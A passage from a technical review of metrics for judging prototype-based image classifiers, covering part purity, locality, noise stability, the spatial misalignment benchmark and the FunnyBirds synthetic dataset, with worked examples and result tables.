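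On CUB, Michalski and colleagues split the ten prototypes whose groups differed most. Purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3 percent. They describe both purity figures as covering only the selected prototypes, but their table lists them next to averages for entire networks. This may be why PIP-Net with ConvNeXt has a purity of 0.84 in their table and 0.92 in the original paper. In a network with 495 prototypes, raising the purity of ten by 0.06 would raise the overall average by only about 0.001.

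The algorithm chose these ten prototypes because they looked mixed, and participants in a user study judged about 92 percent of them inconsistent. Yet their average purity was already 0.84 before the improvement. One of Michalski and colleagues' examples combines throats and heads of different colours. Patches like these can easily share a keypoint, so purity may count them as one part where a person sees two different things.

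For the synthetic FunnyBirds images, Michalski and colleagues use a stricter version of purity called pattern purity. It is 1/k, where k is the number of different combinations of parts in the ten patches. If nine patches show only a wing and the tenth shows a wing and a leg, ordinary purity is 1.0 but pattern purity is 0.5. A five-and-five split would also give 0.5, so a single odd patch lowers the score as much as an even mixture does. In their experiment, pattern purity rose fastest over the first few splits, while accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

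### Purity across related species

Manogaran and colleagues needed purity for a different purpose. Their network, HComP-Net, is designed to find traits that related species share because of a common ancestor. It learns separate prototypes for each branching point in the evolutionary tree, and each prototype should mark the same part in every species below that point. A prototype for the lion's mane would help to identify the cat family, but it wouldn't represent a shared trait because bobcats don't have manes.

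They therefore take the ten best photographs from each species. For each part, they keep the score of the worst species, and the prototype's purity is the highest of these worst scores. Suppose a prototype covers two species, with these results:

| | Species 1 | Species 2 | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Beak | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Its purity is 0.6. Under the original rule it might get 0.9, if all ten of its best matches came from the first species.

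On 190 of CUB's species, HComP-Net had an average purity of 0.77, compared with 0.14 for HPnet, the only earlier network with prototypes at every branching point. HComP-Net learns to flag prototypes that match only some of the species, and its average excludes these, about 17 percent of the total. Without this step, the average was 0.72. The flags do seem to identify bad prototypes, since the network sets them without using the part labels and the flagged prototypes had a purity of only 0.29.

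These scores are hard to compare with the original ones. The lowest of thirty species' scores will usually be lower than the lowest of two, so prototypes near the root of the tree are at a disadvantage. But Manogaran and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their photographs, so no prototype could lose purity by matching a branch or the sea.

### Dividing an object into parts

Pardyl and colleagues use PartImageNet's masks to measure in several ways how well concepts fit parts. "Concept" is the usual word here because some of the systems learn their features without classes. Three of the measures compare how the concepts divide up the object with how people divided it when drawing the masks.

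The first step is to assign each concept to its dominant part, the part on which it appears most often. Suppose that a bird covers 100 grid cells and four concepts divide them up as follows:

| Concept | Head cells | Body cells | Tail cells | Dominant part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2 | 0 | Head |
| 2 | 0 | 30 | 0 | Body |
| 3 | 0 | 28 | 10 | Body |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 | Tail |

Foreground purity, as in clustering, is the share of the object's cells that belong to the dominant part of their assigned concept. Here it is (18 + 30 + 28 + 10)/100, or 86 percent. A decent score is easy to get when one part is large. A single concept covering the whole bird would be assigned to the body and score 60 percent.

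Normalised mutual information (NMI) corrects for this. It measures how much the assigned part tells us about the true part:

NMI = 2 × I(assigned, true) / (H(assigned) + H(true)),

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about a label, and I is the amount by which knowing one label reduces the uncertainty about the other. The four concepts score 0.61. The single concept scores 0, since it gives every cell the same label and so provides no information.

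The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs of cells instead. It is

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E),

where S is the number of pairs that both divisions place in the same part, E is the number expected by chance, and M is the average number of same-part pairs in the two divisions. In the example this is (1,898 − 1,101)/(2,342 − 1,101), or 0.64. The single concept again scores 0.

Both measures normally penalise a system for splitting one part into many concepts. Assigning concepts to parts first removes that penalty, because concepts 2 and 3 both become "body" before the comparison. This is reasonable if the extra concepts capture real differences, such as that between breast and back, but it favours systems with large dictionaries of concepts. At the extreme, a system with a separate concept for every cell would get a perfect score on all three measures, even though nobody could learn anything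 from it.

### Locality, concept consistency and impurity

Wittenmayer and colleagues evaluate each concept in CFM, their dictionary of visual concepts, separately on three measures. Two of these depend on intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. If a concept is active on 100 pixels, a wing covers 200 and they share 80, the IoU is 80/(100 + 200 − 80), or 0.36.

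Locality is the concept's highest IoU with any part. Because the union includes all of the part, a concept must cover most of it to score well. A concept that marks only the wing tip, 40 of the wing's 200 pixels, scores 0.20 even though every pixel it marks is on the wing.

For concept consistency, Wittenmayer and colleagues add up the IoUs for each part across images and keep the part with the largest sum. The same part now has to do well every time. For instance, two concepts might have the following IoUs in three images:

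| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average best IoU | Average for the best single part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | Wing, 0.4 | Wing, 0.4 | Wing, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Concept B | Wing, 0.4 | Tail, 0.4 | Head, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

Locality can't separate them if the best part is chosen anew in each image, but concept consistency can. Concept consistency also requires coverage, though, so a concept that marks the wing tip in every image could score at most 0.20. This is one reason a usable concept can have a score that looks terrible.

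Impurity measures how a concept's activation is spread over the parts. It is the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the activation on each part, and lower is better. A concept entirely on the head has an impurity of 0. With natural logarithms, a 90/10 split between head and body gives 0.33 and an even split gives 0.69. The wing-tip concept gets a perfect 0 here, so impurity is closer to the idea of a prototype with one meaning. However, if the calculation includes only the labelled parts, a concept that covers the wing and half the sky also gets 0.

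CFM's locality on PartImageNet was 44.3 percent and its concept consistency was 15.3. On COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, they were 44.5 and 13.1. When Pardyl and colleagues tested the same published dictionary on PartImageNet, they got a locality of 22.9 and a concept consistency of 12.4. They kept only the 16 strongest concepts in each image, while the original test had no limit. This limit probably explains much of the difference, because a concept that happens to fit a part well is easier to find among thousands than among 16, although they also prepared the images differently.

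A system can score well on one measure and poorly on another. In Pardyl and colleagues' tests, the label-free version of ProtoQuant had the highest foreground purity of the self-supervised methods, at 82.1 percent, but its concept consistency was only 7.3.

### Object and background overlap

Two simpler measures need only an outline of the whole object, which CUB provides. Object overlap measures how much the marked region and the object coincide, and background overlap measures how much of the region lies outside the object. The choice of denominator determines which regions score well.

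If a marked region has 1,000 pixels and 800 of them fall on a bird that covers 16,000, then object overlap is 80 percent of the region and background overlap is 20 percent. These two shares always add up to 100 percent, so reporting one is enough. Measuring overlap as a share of the region rewards small regions in the middle of the bird. As a share of the bird, object overlap is only 5 percent, and the easiest way to raise it is to mark a larger region. Rewarding larger regions makes sense for a method meant to find the whole object, but not for a prototype meant to represent a beak.

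Neither version measures which part the region covers. A prototype that lands on the head in one image and the tail in another gets a perfect score as long as it stays on the bird. Low background overlap isn't always a good sign either, because a network may actually recognise gulls by the sea behind them. A method that moved the region onto the bird would then improve the score but hide the network's reliance on the background.

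### What part labels leave out

All these measures except the two overlaps treat a list of named parts as the correct answer. Nauta and colleagues point out that some prototypes with low purity make perfect sense to people, like one for "anything bright blue". Such a prototype will match a crown on one bird and a wing on another, which alone makes its purity low. The same goes for textures such as spots or stripes, which can appear almost anywhere on the body.

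CUB has no keypoints for some features that birdwatchers use to tell species apart, such as eye rings and wing bars. A prototype for the wing bar might therefore score well or badly depending on how often the wing's keypoint is nearby.

Other useful prototypes cover two parts at once. When Michalski and colleagues split a mixed prototype on FunnyBirds, one of the resulting prototypes represented a red wing together with a leg, which they count as a consistent concept. It counts as pure under pattern purity because the combination is always the same, but impurity would penalise it for dividing its activation between two parts.

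Labels can also make a prototype look better understood than it is. One HComP-Net prototype marks the head in two species of pelican, and Manogaran and colleagues suggest that it represents their white crowns, but it could equally represent the shape of the head. Purity would be the same in both cases, because it measures only where a prototype matches, not what it responds to there.

Wittenmayer and colleagues call part labels a proxy for interpretability and add two other tests. The first, the C² score, uses the features of a DINOv2 network to measure whether a concept marks similar things in different images. It needs no part labels, but it relies on another neural network's measure of similarity instead of people's judgment. For the second, they showed each of about 1,000 concepts to five people, who rated more than half of the concepts mostly or completely consistent. The same concepts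 had a concept consistency of 15.3 percent, which alone would have made them seem much worse.

The best argument for part labels is that they are objective and repeatable. People drew them before these networks existed, so nobody can adjust them to favour a particular method, and anyone can easily rerun the test. Human judgements are less stable. In Michalski and colleagues' study, participants agreed on how to sort the patches 89 percent of the time for birds but only 50 percent of the time for cats and dogs. A researcher comparing twenty versions of a network can't recruit a new panel for each one, and the panels might disagree.

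This is a good argument for using the labels, but they are still incomplete. High purity is fairly strong evidence that a prototype's best matches fall on one part, but low purity is much weaker evidence that a prototype is meaningless, because it could also come from a colour, a texture, a coarse grid or a misplaced patch. Looking at the ten patches will often show the cause, and doing this for a few hundred prototypes takes an afternoon.

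## Perturbed photographs: stability and dependence on pixels outside the marked region

Consistency, purity and the mask measures all use unaltered photographs. They can show that a prototype usually lands on the beak, but not that the beak produces the match. Finding out what a match depends on requires changing some pixels and measuring how the match changes. One test adds noise to the whole photograph and checks whether the prototype stays on the same part. Another changes only the pixels outside the marked region, which should not affect the match if it depends only on that region.

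### The stability score

Huang and colleagues introduced the stability score together with the consistency score, and it uses the same boxes and keypoints. For each test photograph of a prototype's species, they list the keypoints in the box, add random noise to every pixel, run the network again and list the keypoints in the new box. The prototype counts as stable in that photograph if the two lists are identical. For one prototype,

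stability = (photographs with the same keypoints before and after noise) / (all test photographs of the species),

and the network's score is the average over its prototypes. There is no pass threshold, so a prototype that keeps its keypoints in 23 of 30 photographs contributes 0.77.

The lists have to match exactly, which produces some odd results:

| Keypoints before noise | Keypoints after noise | Result |
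|---|---|---|
| Beak, forehead, left eye | Beak, forehead, left eye | Stable |
| Beak, forehead, left eye | Beak, forehead | Unstable |
| Beak, forehead, left eye | Tail | Unstable |
| None | None | Stable |

In the second row, the box may have moved only a few pixels and lost a keypoint near its edge, but this counts as much as a jump to the tail. Head prototypes probably fail this way more often than others, because the head has so many keypoints that one is likely to be near the box's edge. Having so many keypoints also makes the consistency test easier for head prototypes to pass, so it biases the two scores in opposite directions.

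The last row shows a bigger problem. A prototype that always marks the sky has no keypoints in its box before or after the noise is added, so its stability score is perfect, even if the box moves from one patch of sky to another. A high stability score therefore doesn't show that a prototype marks any part of the bird.

The noise comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, but Huang and colleagues don't say on what scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, then 0.2 is 51 of the 255 brightness levels, and the photograph would look very grainy. Networks usually receive rescaled values, and on that scale 0.2 is only about 11 levels. *Tell me why* describes the changes as invisible to the human eye, which fits the smaller figure much better. The scale matters because failing to find a wing again in a very grainy photograph is more forgivable than failing when the photograph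 looks the same.

### How stable the prototypes are

In their supplement, Huang and colleagues tried two variants of the score. One ignores keypoints and requires the boxes before and after the noise to have an intersection over union of at least 0.8, so a 72-pixel box can move sideways by up to 8 pixels and still pass. The other keeps the keypoints but uses adversarial noise, which is designed to disrupt the prototype's similarity map as much as possible. An algorithm calculates how each pixel affects the map, then adjusts the pixels in small steps to lower the ten highest values and raise the ten lowest.

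These are the results on CUB with a ResNet34 backbone, in percent:

| Network | Random noise | Random noise, box overlap | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 21.6 | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| ProtoPNet | 53.8 | 35.1 | 26.2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 57.0 | 41.4 | 36.5 |
| ProtoPool | 57.6 | 38.5 | 39.9 |
| TesNet | 65.4 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| SDFA-SA, full version | 72.1 | 70.4 | 60.8 |

The keypoints in a ProtoPNet box change almost half the time with random noise and about three quarters of the time with adversarial noise. ProtoTree does far worse, even though its score covers only each prototype's 30 best-matching photographs.

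The box overlap column shows changes that the keypoint score misses. ProtoPNet's boxes keep the same keypoints in 53.8 percent of cases but pass the overlap test in only 35.1 percent. In at least 18.7 percent of cases, the box moved too far to pass but kept the same keypoints. Some of these boxes probably moved across the background and others between keypoints on the bird. The gap is about as large for ProtoPool but only 1.7 points for the full SDFA-SA, so the original keypoint score makes ProtoPNet look closer to SDFA-SA than it is.

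The ranking by stability also changes more between backbones than the ranking by consistency. The five earlier networks have the same order of consistency on all five backbones, but on VGG19 TesNet's stability is 58.2, below ProtoPNet's 60.4 and ProtoPool's 62.7. ProtoPNet's stability varies only between 53.8 and 60.4 across the backbones, although its consistency doubles. ProtoTree is always far behind, at 19.8 to 28.9. Among the other earlier networks, a lead of three or four points could easily disappear with another backbone.

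Stability also depends on the rule for placing the box. When Carmichael and colleagues placed PixPNet's boxes by receptive field instead of by the enlarged similarity map, stability rose on all ten backbones they tried. The smallest gain was about one point, but on one VGG19 backbone the score rose from 46.0 to 64.2. The network was the same both times, and this gain is larger than the gap between ProtoPNet and TesNet in the table.

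With these boxes, PixPNet's stability was also highest for the three backbones in which each cell of the feature map could depend on about 70 percent of the photograph. They scored 62 to 65, while the seven with smaller receptive fields scored 42 to 52. This may be because a larger field averages the noise over more pixels. So a designer who only wanted a high stability score might choose a network whose matches can depend on most of the image, which makes it harder to tell how a small marked region relates to the match.

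Among the later networks that Carretero and colleagues list, PIP-Net has the highest stability, at 89.7. This is expected, because its training rewards assigning the same prototype to two altered versions of a patch. Their own network, OPAL, scores 75.9, and it loses 10.8 points without the two components that also support its consistency. ProtoPShare has a stability of 58.8 but a consistency of only 9.9. Its prototypes mark different parts in different photographs, but they mostly stay on the same part within one photograph when noise is added.

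### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Noise over the whole photograph changes the marked region as well as everything else, so it can't show which pixels a match depends on. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) designed a test for this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They argue that users take the marked region to be the part of the image that produced the match. If pixels elsewhere can change the match, the explanation misleads users, and Sacha and colleagues call this spatial misalignment.

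They define it as the largest change in the similarity map that anyone could cause from outside the region:

Δ = max ‖sim(p, f(x)) − sim(p, f(x̄))‖.

Here x is the photograph, f(x) is its feature map, p is the prototype, and x̄ can be any image that differs from x only outside the marked region. If Δ is zero, the outside pixels have no influence. Trying every x̄ is impossible, so the benchmark uses an algorithm to search for a harmful one.

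For each test photograph, the algorithm starts from the prototype with the highest score. It draws the smallest rectangle around the top 10 percent of values in the enlarged similarity map, twice the share that ProtoPNet's own software uses. For a 224 by 224 photograph, the rectangle is a square about 71 pixels wide if the highest values lie close together. The algorithm leaves the pixels inside the rectangle unchanged.

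The algorithm, projected gradient descent, calculates whether making each pixel outside the box brighter or darker would lower the prototype's score. It shifts each of these pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the score, recalculates, and repeats this 40 times. A pixel can change by at most 0.01 per step and 0.4 in total. Huang and colleagues also use this method for their adversarial noise, but they let it change the whole photograph.

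### Location, activation and rank

Sacha and colleagues then compare the original photograph with the altered one. Three of their measures concern the prototype:

- Prototypical part location change: PLC = 1 − |B ∩ B′| / |B ∪ B′|
- Prototypical part activation change: PAC = (g − g′) / g
- Prototypical part rank change: PRC = r′ − r

B is the marked box, g is the prototype's score, and r is the number of prototypes from other species with a higher score. The dash marks the values after the change. The benchmark reports averages over all test photographs, with PLC and PAC in percent. Lower is better for all three measures. A fourth measure is the loss of classification accuracy, in percentage points.

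Suppose a "woodpecker head" prototype has a score of 4.0, the highest in the photograph, and a box of 70 by 70 pixels. If its score is 3.0 after the change, its PAC is (4.0 − 3.0)/4.0, or 25 percent.

The box has also moved 14 pixels to the right. The old and new boxes share 56 × 70 = 3,920 pixels and together cover 5,880, so the PLC is 1 − 3,920/5,880, or 33 percent. Two prototypes for other species, scoring 3.4 and 3.1, are now ahead of the woodpecker head. No prototype was ahead of it before, so the PRC is 2.

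Very different changes can produce the same average PLC. An average of 24 percent could mean that every box moved sideways by about 10 pixels, which few users would notice, or that 24 percent of the boxes moved somewhere else entirely and the rest didn't move.

### Results for four networks

Sacha and colleagues trained each network three times on CUB with a ResNet34 backbone and averaged the results.

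| Network | PLC | PAC | PRC | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 | 8.2 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 | 5.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 | 4.8 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 | 12.1 |

Changing only pixels outside the marked box lowers the score of ProtoPNet's strongest prototype by almost a quarter, and on average 13 or 14 prototypes from other species overtake it. This is a problem because the explanation uses the box to show users where to look.

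The other rows are harder to rank. ProtoPool's boxes move the most, but its accuracy falls the least. ProtoTree's scores fall by only 6.5 percent, but it loses more accuracy than any other network. This may be because a modest change in one match near the top of its decision tree can send a photograph towards a different set of species.

ProtoTree's low PAC is also surprising because, in Xu-Darme and colleagues' comparison, over half of the regions that the enlarged map marked for a ProtoTree missed the bird entirely. If the boxes here were as badly placed, the algorithm could have altered the bird itself, and the score should have dropped sharply. The two groups trained different networks and drew the regions differently, which may explain some of the conflict.

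The results also depend on the backbone. With VGG16, ProtoPNet's PAC was only 7.0 and its PRC 1.2. Sacha and colleagues think VGG16's narrower receptive field is the likely reason, which fits their account of the problem. Accuracy still fell from 71.0 to 64.9 percent, so the classifier was not much more robust to changes outside the marked region. On Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 car models, ProtoPNet with ResNet34 did worse than on CUB, with a PLC of 35.3 and a PAC of 28.4. TesNet's scores were similar on the two datasets.

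### When a small PAC means little

PAC divides one score by another, so it depends on the formula that turns distances into scores. The woodpecker head in the earlier 3 by 3 example had a squared distance of 0.02 from its prototype and a similarity of 3.9 under ProtoPNet's logarithmic formula. A PAC of 23.7 percent would lower the similarity to 3.0, which corresponds to a squared distance of 0.052.

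TesNet measures similarity by projecting the image's vectors onto the prototype. If both vectors have length 1, this similarity is 1 − d²/2, where d is the distance between them. The same increase in d², from 0.02 to 0.052, would lower the similarity from 0.990 to 0.974, a PAC of 1.6 percent. So two networks whose features moved equally far could have PACs of 23.7 and 1.6 percent. Real vectors need not have length 1 or start so close together, but the example shows that the choice of formula could produce a gap like the one between ProtoPNet and TesNet.

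Sacha and colleagues retrained TesNet without the training terms that set it apart, and its PAC fell from 3.4 to 2.2 and then to 1.6. They conclude that its similarity function is probably the main reason for its good results. They count the low PAC as robustness, but some of it may only reflect similarity scores that vary less in general.

At least part of TesNet's advantage is real, though. PRC compares prototypes within one network, so stretching or compressing all their scores in the same way wouldn't change it. TesNet leads on PRC by 2.9 to 13.5. Its boxes also move less and it loses less accuracy, but these gaps are much smaller than the sevenfold difference in PAC.

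Recent networks provide a more extreme case. Janusz and colleagues ran the benchmark on several of them, including their own ProtoQuant and InfoDisent, which builds prototypes from the features of a frozen backbone. (They also list ProtoTree, but most of that row repeats ProtoPNet's figures, so the original results are safer.)

| Network | PLC | PAC | PRC | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt | 11.72 | 6.80 | 0.34 | 1.73 |
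| ProtoQuant, vision transformer | 20.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| ProtoViT | 21.68 | 2.92 | 1.28 | 2.60 |
| InfoDisent | 0.37 | 0.11 | 13.66 | 16.45 |

Changing the pixels outside the marked region hardly moves InfoDisent's strongest prototype or lowers its score, so its PLC and PAC results are nearly perfect. But the same changes lower the network's accuracy by 16.45 points, and nearly 14 prototypes from other species overtake the strongest one. The changed pixels must have raised the scores of those other prototypes. A user would see almost the same box and score next to a different answer.

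Another possibility is that the algorithm failed to find a harmful change for InfoDisent's strongest prototype. Projected gradient descent uses the score's gradient to choose which way to move each pixel, and the gradient is a poor guide when the score barely responds to small changes, as can happen near the score's maximum. ProtoQuant's scores can't exceed 1, for example, so its tiny PAC with the vision transformer could partly reflect this limit. Its accuracy loss of 0.35 points is better evidence that the network withstands the changes.

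Yet ProtoQuant's boxes have a PLC of 20.30 in the same test. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to how the software draws the regions. If several cells have nearly equal scores, a negligible change could move the box from one to another.

### Training a network to ignore the surroundings

Sacha and colleagues also propose a remedy with two parts. The first is an alignment loss, a penalty during training. The network processes each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside the marked region of one randomly chosen prototype blacked out. The penalty is the difference between the prototype's two similarity maps,

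L = ‖s − s̄‖,

times a weight that sets how much it counts against classification. A prototype that depends only on its region should have the same map both times.

The other part is random masking. The software places one to six rectangles on half of the training photographs, each 10 to 50 percent of the photograph's width and height. It fills a rectangle with grey or random noise, or adds noise to what is there. The network has to recognise partly obscured birds, so it can't rely too much on any one area.

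For ProtoPNet on CUB, with the highest weight they tried for the alignment loss, the results were:

| Training | PLC | PAC | PRC | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| Alignment loss only | 18.3 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 73.3 | 66.5 |
| Random masking only | 16.7 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| Both | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 | 74.0 |

The combination cut PAC from 23.7 to 1.7 with almost no change in accuracy. Masking alone achieved most of that reduction and also made the network more accurate, both before and after the changes. Masking adds almost no training time, while the alignment loss adds about 40 percent. For a bird classifier, masking alone seems the better choice unless the position of the box is very important.

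This doesn't hold on Stanford Cars, where masking alone left ProtoPNet's PAC almost unchanged at 28.3. The alignment loss alone reduced PAC to 1.7, but changes outside the box still lowered accuracy by about 10 points. With both masking and the alignment loss, PAC was 1.3 and accuracy dropped by only 1.4 points. Sacha and colleagues' results for the other networks on CUB also differ. TesNet did best with masking alone, which reduced its PAC to 0.1 and its PLC to 9.0. ProtoTree did best with both, which reduced its accuracy drop from 12.1 to 4.9 points.

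ProtoPool barely improved, and its best version still had a PLC of 30.0 and a PAC of 8.4. Sacha and colleagues suspect that its scoring rule is the cause. The rule subtracts the average of the similarity map from the highest value. In the 3 by 3 woodpecker example, the highest value is 3.9 and the average is about 1.2, so the score would be 2.7. If a change to the background raised the average by 0.5, the score would fall to 2.2 even though the head matched as well as before. Training cannot make such a score depend only on the marked region, because the average covers the whole map.

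### Truer explanations or a better test score

Training and testing change the photographs in different ways, which is the best evidence that the remedy does more than fit the test. The networks learn from black surroundings and random rectangles, but the benchmark adds noise that an algorithm has optimised against each photograph. PAC, PRC and accuracy after the changes also all improve. Merely compressing ProtoPNet's scores would have lowered PAC, but it would not have moved PRC from about 13.5 or raised accuracy by almost six points.

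However, the alignment loss and the benchmark both find the region from the top 10 percent of the enlarged map. The loss trains the network to produce the same map when everything outside it is black, which is close to what the benchmark rewards. Sacha and colleagues report only their own measures and accuracy for the retrained networks. An independent check would use relevance propagation to trace the match back to its pixels and see whether more of them now lie inside the box.

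A network trained on thousands of masked photographs may simply cope better with damaged photographs of any kind, and so do well on the benchmark without changing which parts of a clean photograph it uses. Its higher accuracy on unaltered photographs suggests that masking improves the classifier in general, which makes it harder to tell how much the explanations improved.

Even if the remedy works fully, it only makes the score depend on what is inside the box. That box covers at least a tenth of the photograph and might contain a beak, an eye and a patch of red feathers. Nothing in the training makes the prototype match the same feature each time, so a perfectly aligned prototype could still have low purity.

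Carmichael and colleagues' PixPNet cuts the backbone off at an early layer, so each cell of the feature map depends on only a limited part of the photograph. If the marked region includes everything that the cell most similar to the prototype depends on, changes outside the region are guaranteed not to lower that cell's similarity. They could still raise another cell's similarity above it and move the box, so PLC could be positive but PAC could not.

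The guarantee comes with somewhat lower accuracy. Carmichael and colleagues report 75.3 percent accuracy when each cell draws on an average of 9.7 percent of the photograph, and 80.1 percent when each draws on about 70 percent. Sacha and colleagues' training does not lower ProtoPNet's accuracy, but it provides only evidence from the changes they tried. I would need the guarantee to claim that no outside pixel can matter.

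### Worst cases and ordinary photographs

A large PAC proves that the pixels outside the box can change the score. Those pixels may still contribute little to the score in ordinary photographs, because the algorithm can produce a large PAC by adding up an enormous number of tiny effects.

In a 224 by 224 photograph, about 45,000 pixels lie outside a box that covers 10 percent of the image. Each has three colour values, which makes about 135,000 numbers to adjust. Suppose that changing any one of them by a full unit would move the prototype's score by just 0.0001, up for some and down for others. If the algorithm changes each by 0.1 in the harmful direction, the score falls by

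135,000 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 1.35.

A score of 4.0 would become 2.65, a PAC of 34 percent. If the same changes had random directions, most would cancel out, and the typical effect would be about √135,000 × 0.1 × 0.0001, or 0.004, which is too small to notice. The same network would therefore look perfectly aligned in a test that used random changes and badly misaligned in a test that used the original ones.

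A ProtoPNet match may depend strongly on a small patch and very weakly on the rest of the image. This would explain both the benchmark result and the deletion experiment by Xu-Darme and colleagues, in which removing under 2 percent of the pixels destroyed most of a match.

Random noise outside the box comes closer to ordinary conditions. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) uses a mild version with a standard deviation of 0.05. But random noise has the opposite weakness. It leaves the branch, the sea and the rest of the bird recognisable, so a prototype that relies on the sea behind a gull could easily pass. Neither kind of noise tests whether the prototype would still match if the same wing appeared in front of something else, which is probably what a user wants to know.

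Altered photographs may also be unlike anything in the training data. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the limit of 0.4 applies to each value, the algorithm can change a value by up to 102 of the 255 brightness levels. If the limit applies instead to the rescaled values that networks usually receive, the maximum is about 23 levels. Even then, the changes form a pattern that no camera would produce, so the network's score for such an image may be a poor guide to how it scores real birds. Blacking out the surroundings has the same problem, because it creates hard edges that a network could mistake for part of the object.

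Testing the worst case is appropriate when someone might tamper with the images, because an attacker can change the model's answer while the explanation still points to an untouched wing. It matters less for a birdwatcher who wants to know why an app identified a woodpecker.

The benchmark also can't distinguish between two faults that need different repairs. In the first, the match depends on pixels all over the photograph, which calls for a different network or different training. In the second, the match depends on a small region but the box is drawn in the wrong place, so the algorithm can alter the pixels the match depends on. Better software for drawing the box would fix the second fault. Repeating the test with boxes from relevance propagation would help to tell the two apart.

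A control would also make the scores easier to interpret, because Sacha and colleagues' figures alone don't show whether the marked box holds more of the evidence than a random box of the same size. A researcher could protect a random box instead of the marked one and let the algorithm change everything else, including the marked region. If the score fell by 24 percent with the marked box protected and by 90 percent with a random one, the marked box would clearly hold most of the evidence. If it fell by 24 and 26 percent, the marked box would be little better than a guess.

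Pasting the marked region into another photograph could test whether a prototype depends on ordinary context. For example, a gull's wing pasted over a forest would show fairly directly whether the prototype depends on the sea. But pasting leaves a visible seam, the light may not match, and the rest of the gull is removed along with the water. Rendered images of birds avoid most of these problems because software can remove a single part and redraw the whole picture without it.

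## FunnyBirds: a synthetic data set with known evidence

When a network labels a photograph "woodpecker", we do not know whether it relied on the head, the wing or the branch. If researchers paint over the head and the label changes, the cause could be the unfamiliar patch of paint rather than the missing head.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) replaces the photographs with computer-drawn cartoon birds. Its software can redraw a scene without the beak, and the networks' training data includes birds with missing parts so that it covers such pictures.

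### The birds

Every bird starts as the same plain body, to which the software attaches a beak, eyes, feet, wings and a tail. Hesse and colleagues designed 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 6 kinds of wings and 9 tails, which differ in shape, colour or both. These parts allow 2,592 combinations, and 50 of them, drawn at random, are the species in the data set.

The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4 percent of the test birds correctly, so the images contain enough information to tell the species apart. Hesse and colleagues also tried textured parts and real photographs as backgrounds, but the networks learned to ignore them and the results barely changed, so the final dataset uses the simpler images.

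In half of the training images, the software removes between zero and five parts at random. A bird with missing parts may fit several species, so the training labels give equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts. If only a tail is left and five species have that tail, each of them gets 20 percent. With all five parts removed, the networks did no better than chance, which confirms that the background doesn't reveal the species.

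If every number of missing parts is equally likely, about 4,200 training images lack exactly one part. Because the training images include birds without beaks, a drop in the network's score on a beakless test bird should come from the loss of the beak rather than from the image being unfamiliar. But this training also changes the network under test, because it has to learn to recognise a species from whatever parts remain, which an ordinary classifier doesn't need to do.

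### Putting heatmaps and prototypes on one scale

Many explanation methods produce a heatmap, which gives every pixel an importance. ProtoPNet produces boxes and similarity scores instead. To score both, Hesse and colleagues convert each explanation into two simpler results, using what they call interface functions:

- PI, the part importance, is a number for each of the five parts.
- P is the set of parts that count as important.

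For a heatmap, PI is the sum of the pixel values inside the part's mask, which is widened slightly to include the edges. P contains every part whose PI is more than t percent of the heatmap's total.

For ProtoPNet, Hesse and colleagues use only the prototypes of the species in question. Each prototype gives every pixel in its box a value equal to its similarity score times its class weight, and gives nothing to pixels outside the box. The importance of a part is then

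PI(part) = Σ (similarity × class weight × number of the part's pixels in the box),

summed over the prototypes. Suppose that a species has two prototypes, both with a class weight of 1:

| | Similarity | Beak pixels in box | Eye pixels in box | Wing pixels in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype A | 4 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Prototype B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| **Part importance** | | **400** | **160** | **900** |

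The beak has the stronger match, but the wings get more than twice as much importance because they cover more pixels. The eyes get an importance of 160 only because they are close to the beak. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, show a worse case where one box covers nearly the whole bird. The eyes get an importance of 333 from that box, but 0 from the similarity map used to draw it. They recommend adding up the weighted similarity maps instead of the boxes, which changes ProtoPNet's scores considerably.

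For ProtoPNet, P contains every part that has at least t percent of its pixels inside the boxes. At t = 2, a box that covers 2 percent of a wing is enough to put the wing in P, whereas a heatmap must place more than 2 percent of its total importance there. The software automatically chooses the t that best balances naming too few parts against naming too many. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, describes a search from 1 to 50 percent.

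### Completeness

Four protocols test whether P contains the right parts. In the formulas, N is the number of test images, f(x) is the species the network predicts for image x, and square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise.

The controlled synthetic data check uses the design of the species. For each species, Hesse and colleagues know every set of parts S₁, S₂ and so on that is enough to identify it. The score is

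CSDC = (1/N) Σ maxᵢ |P ∩ Sᵢ| / |Sᵢ|.

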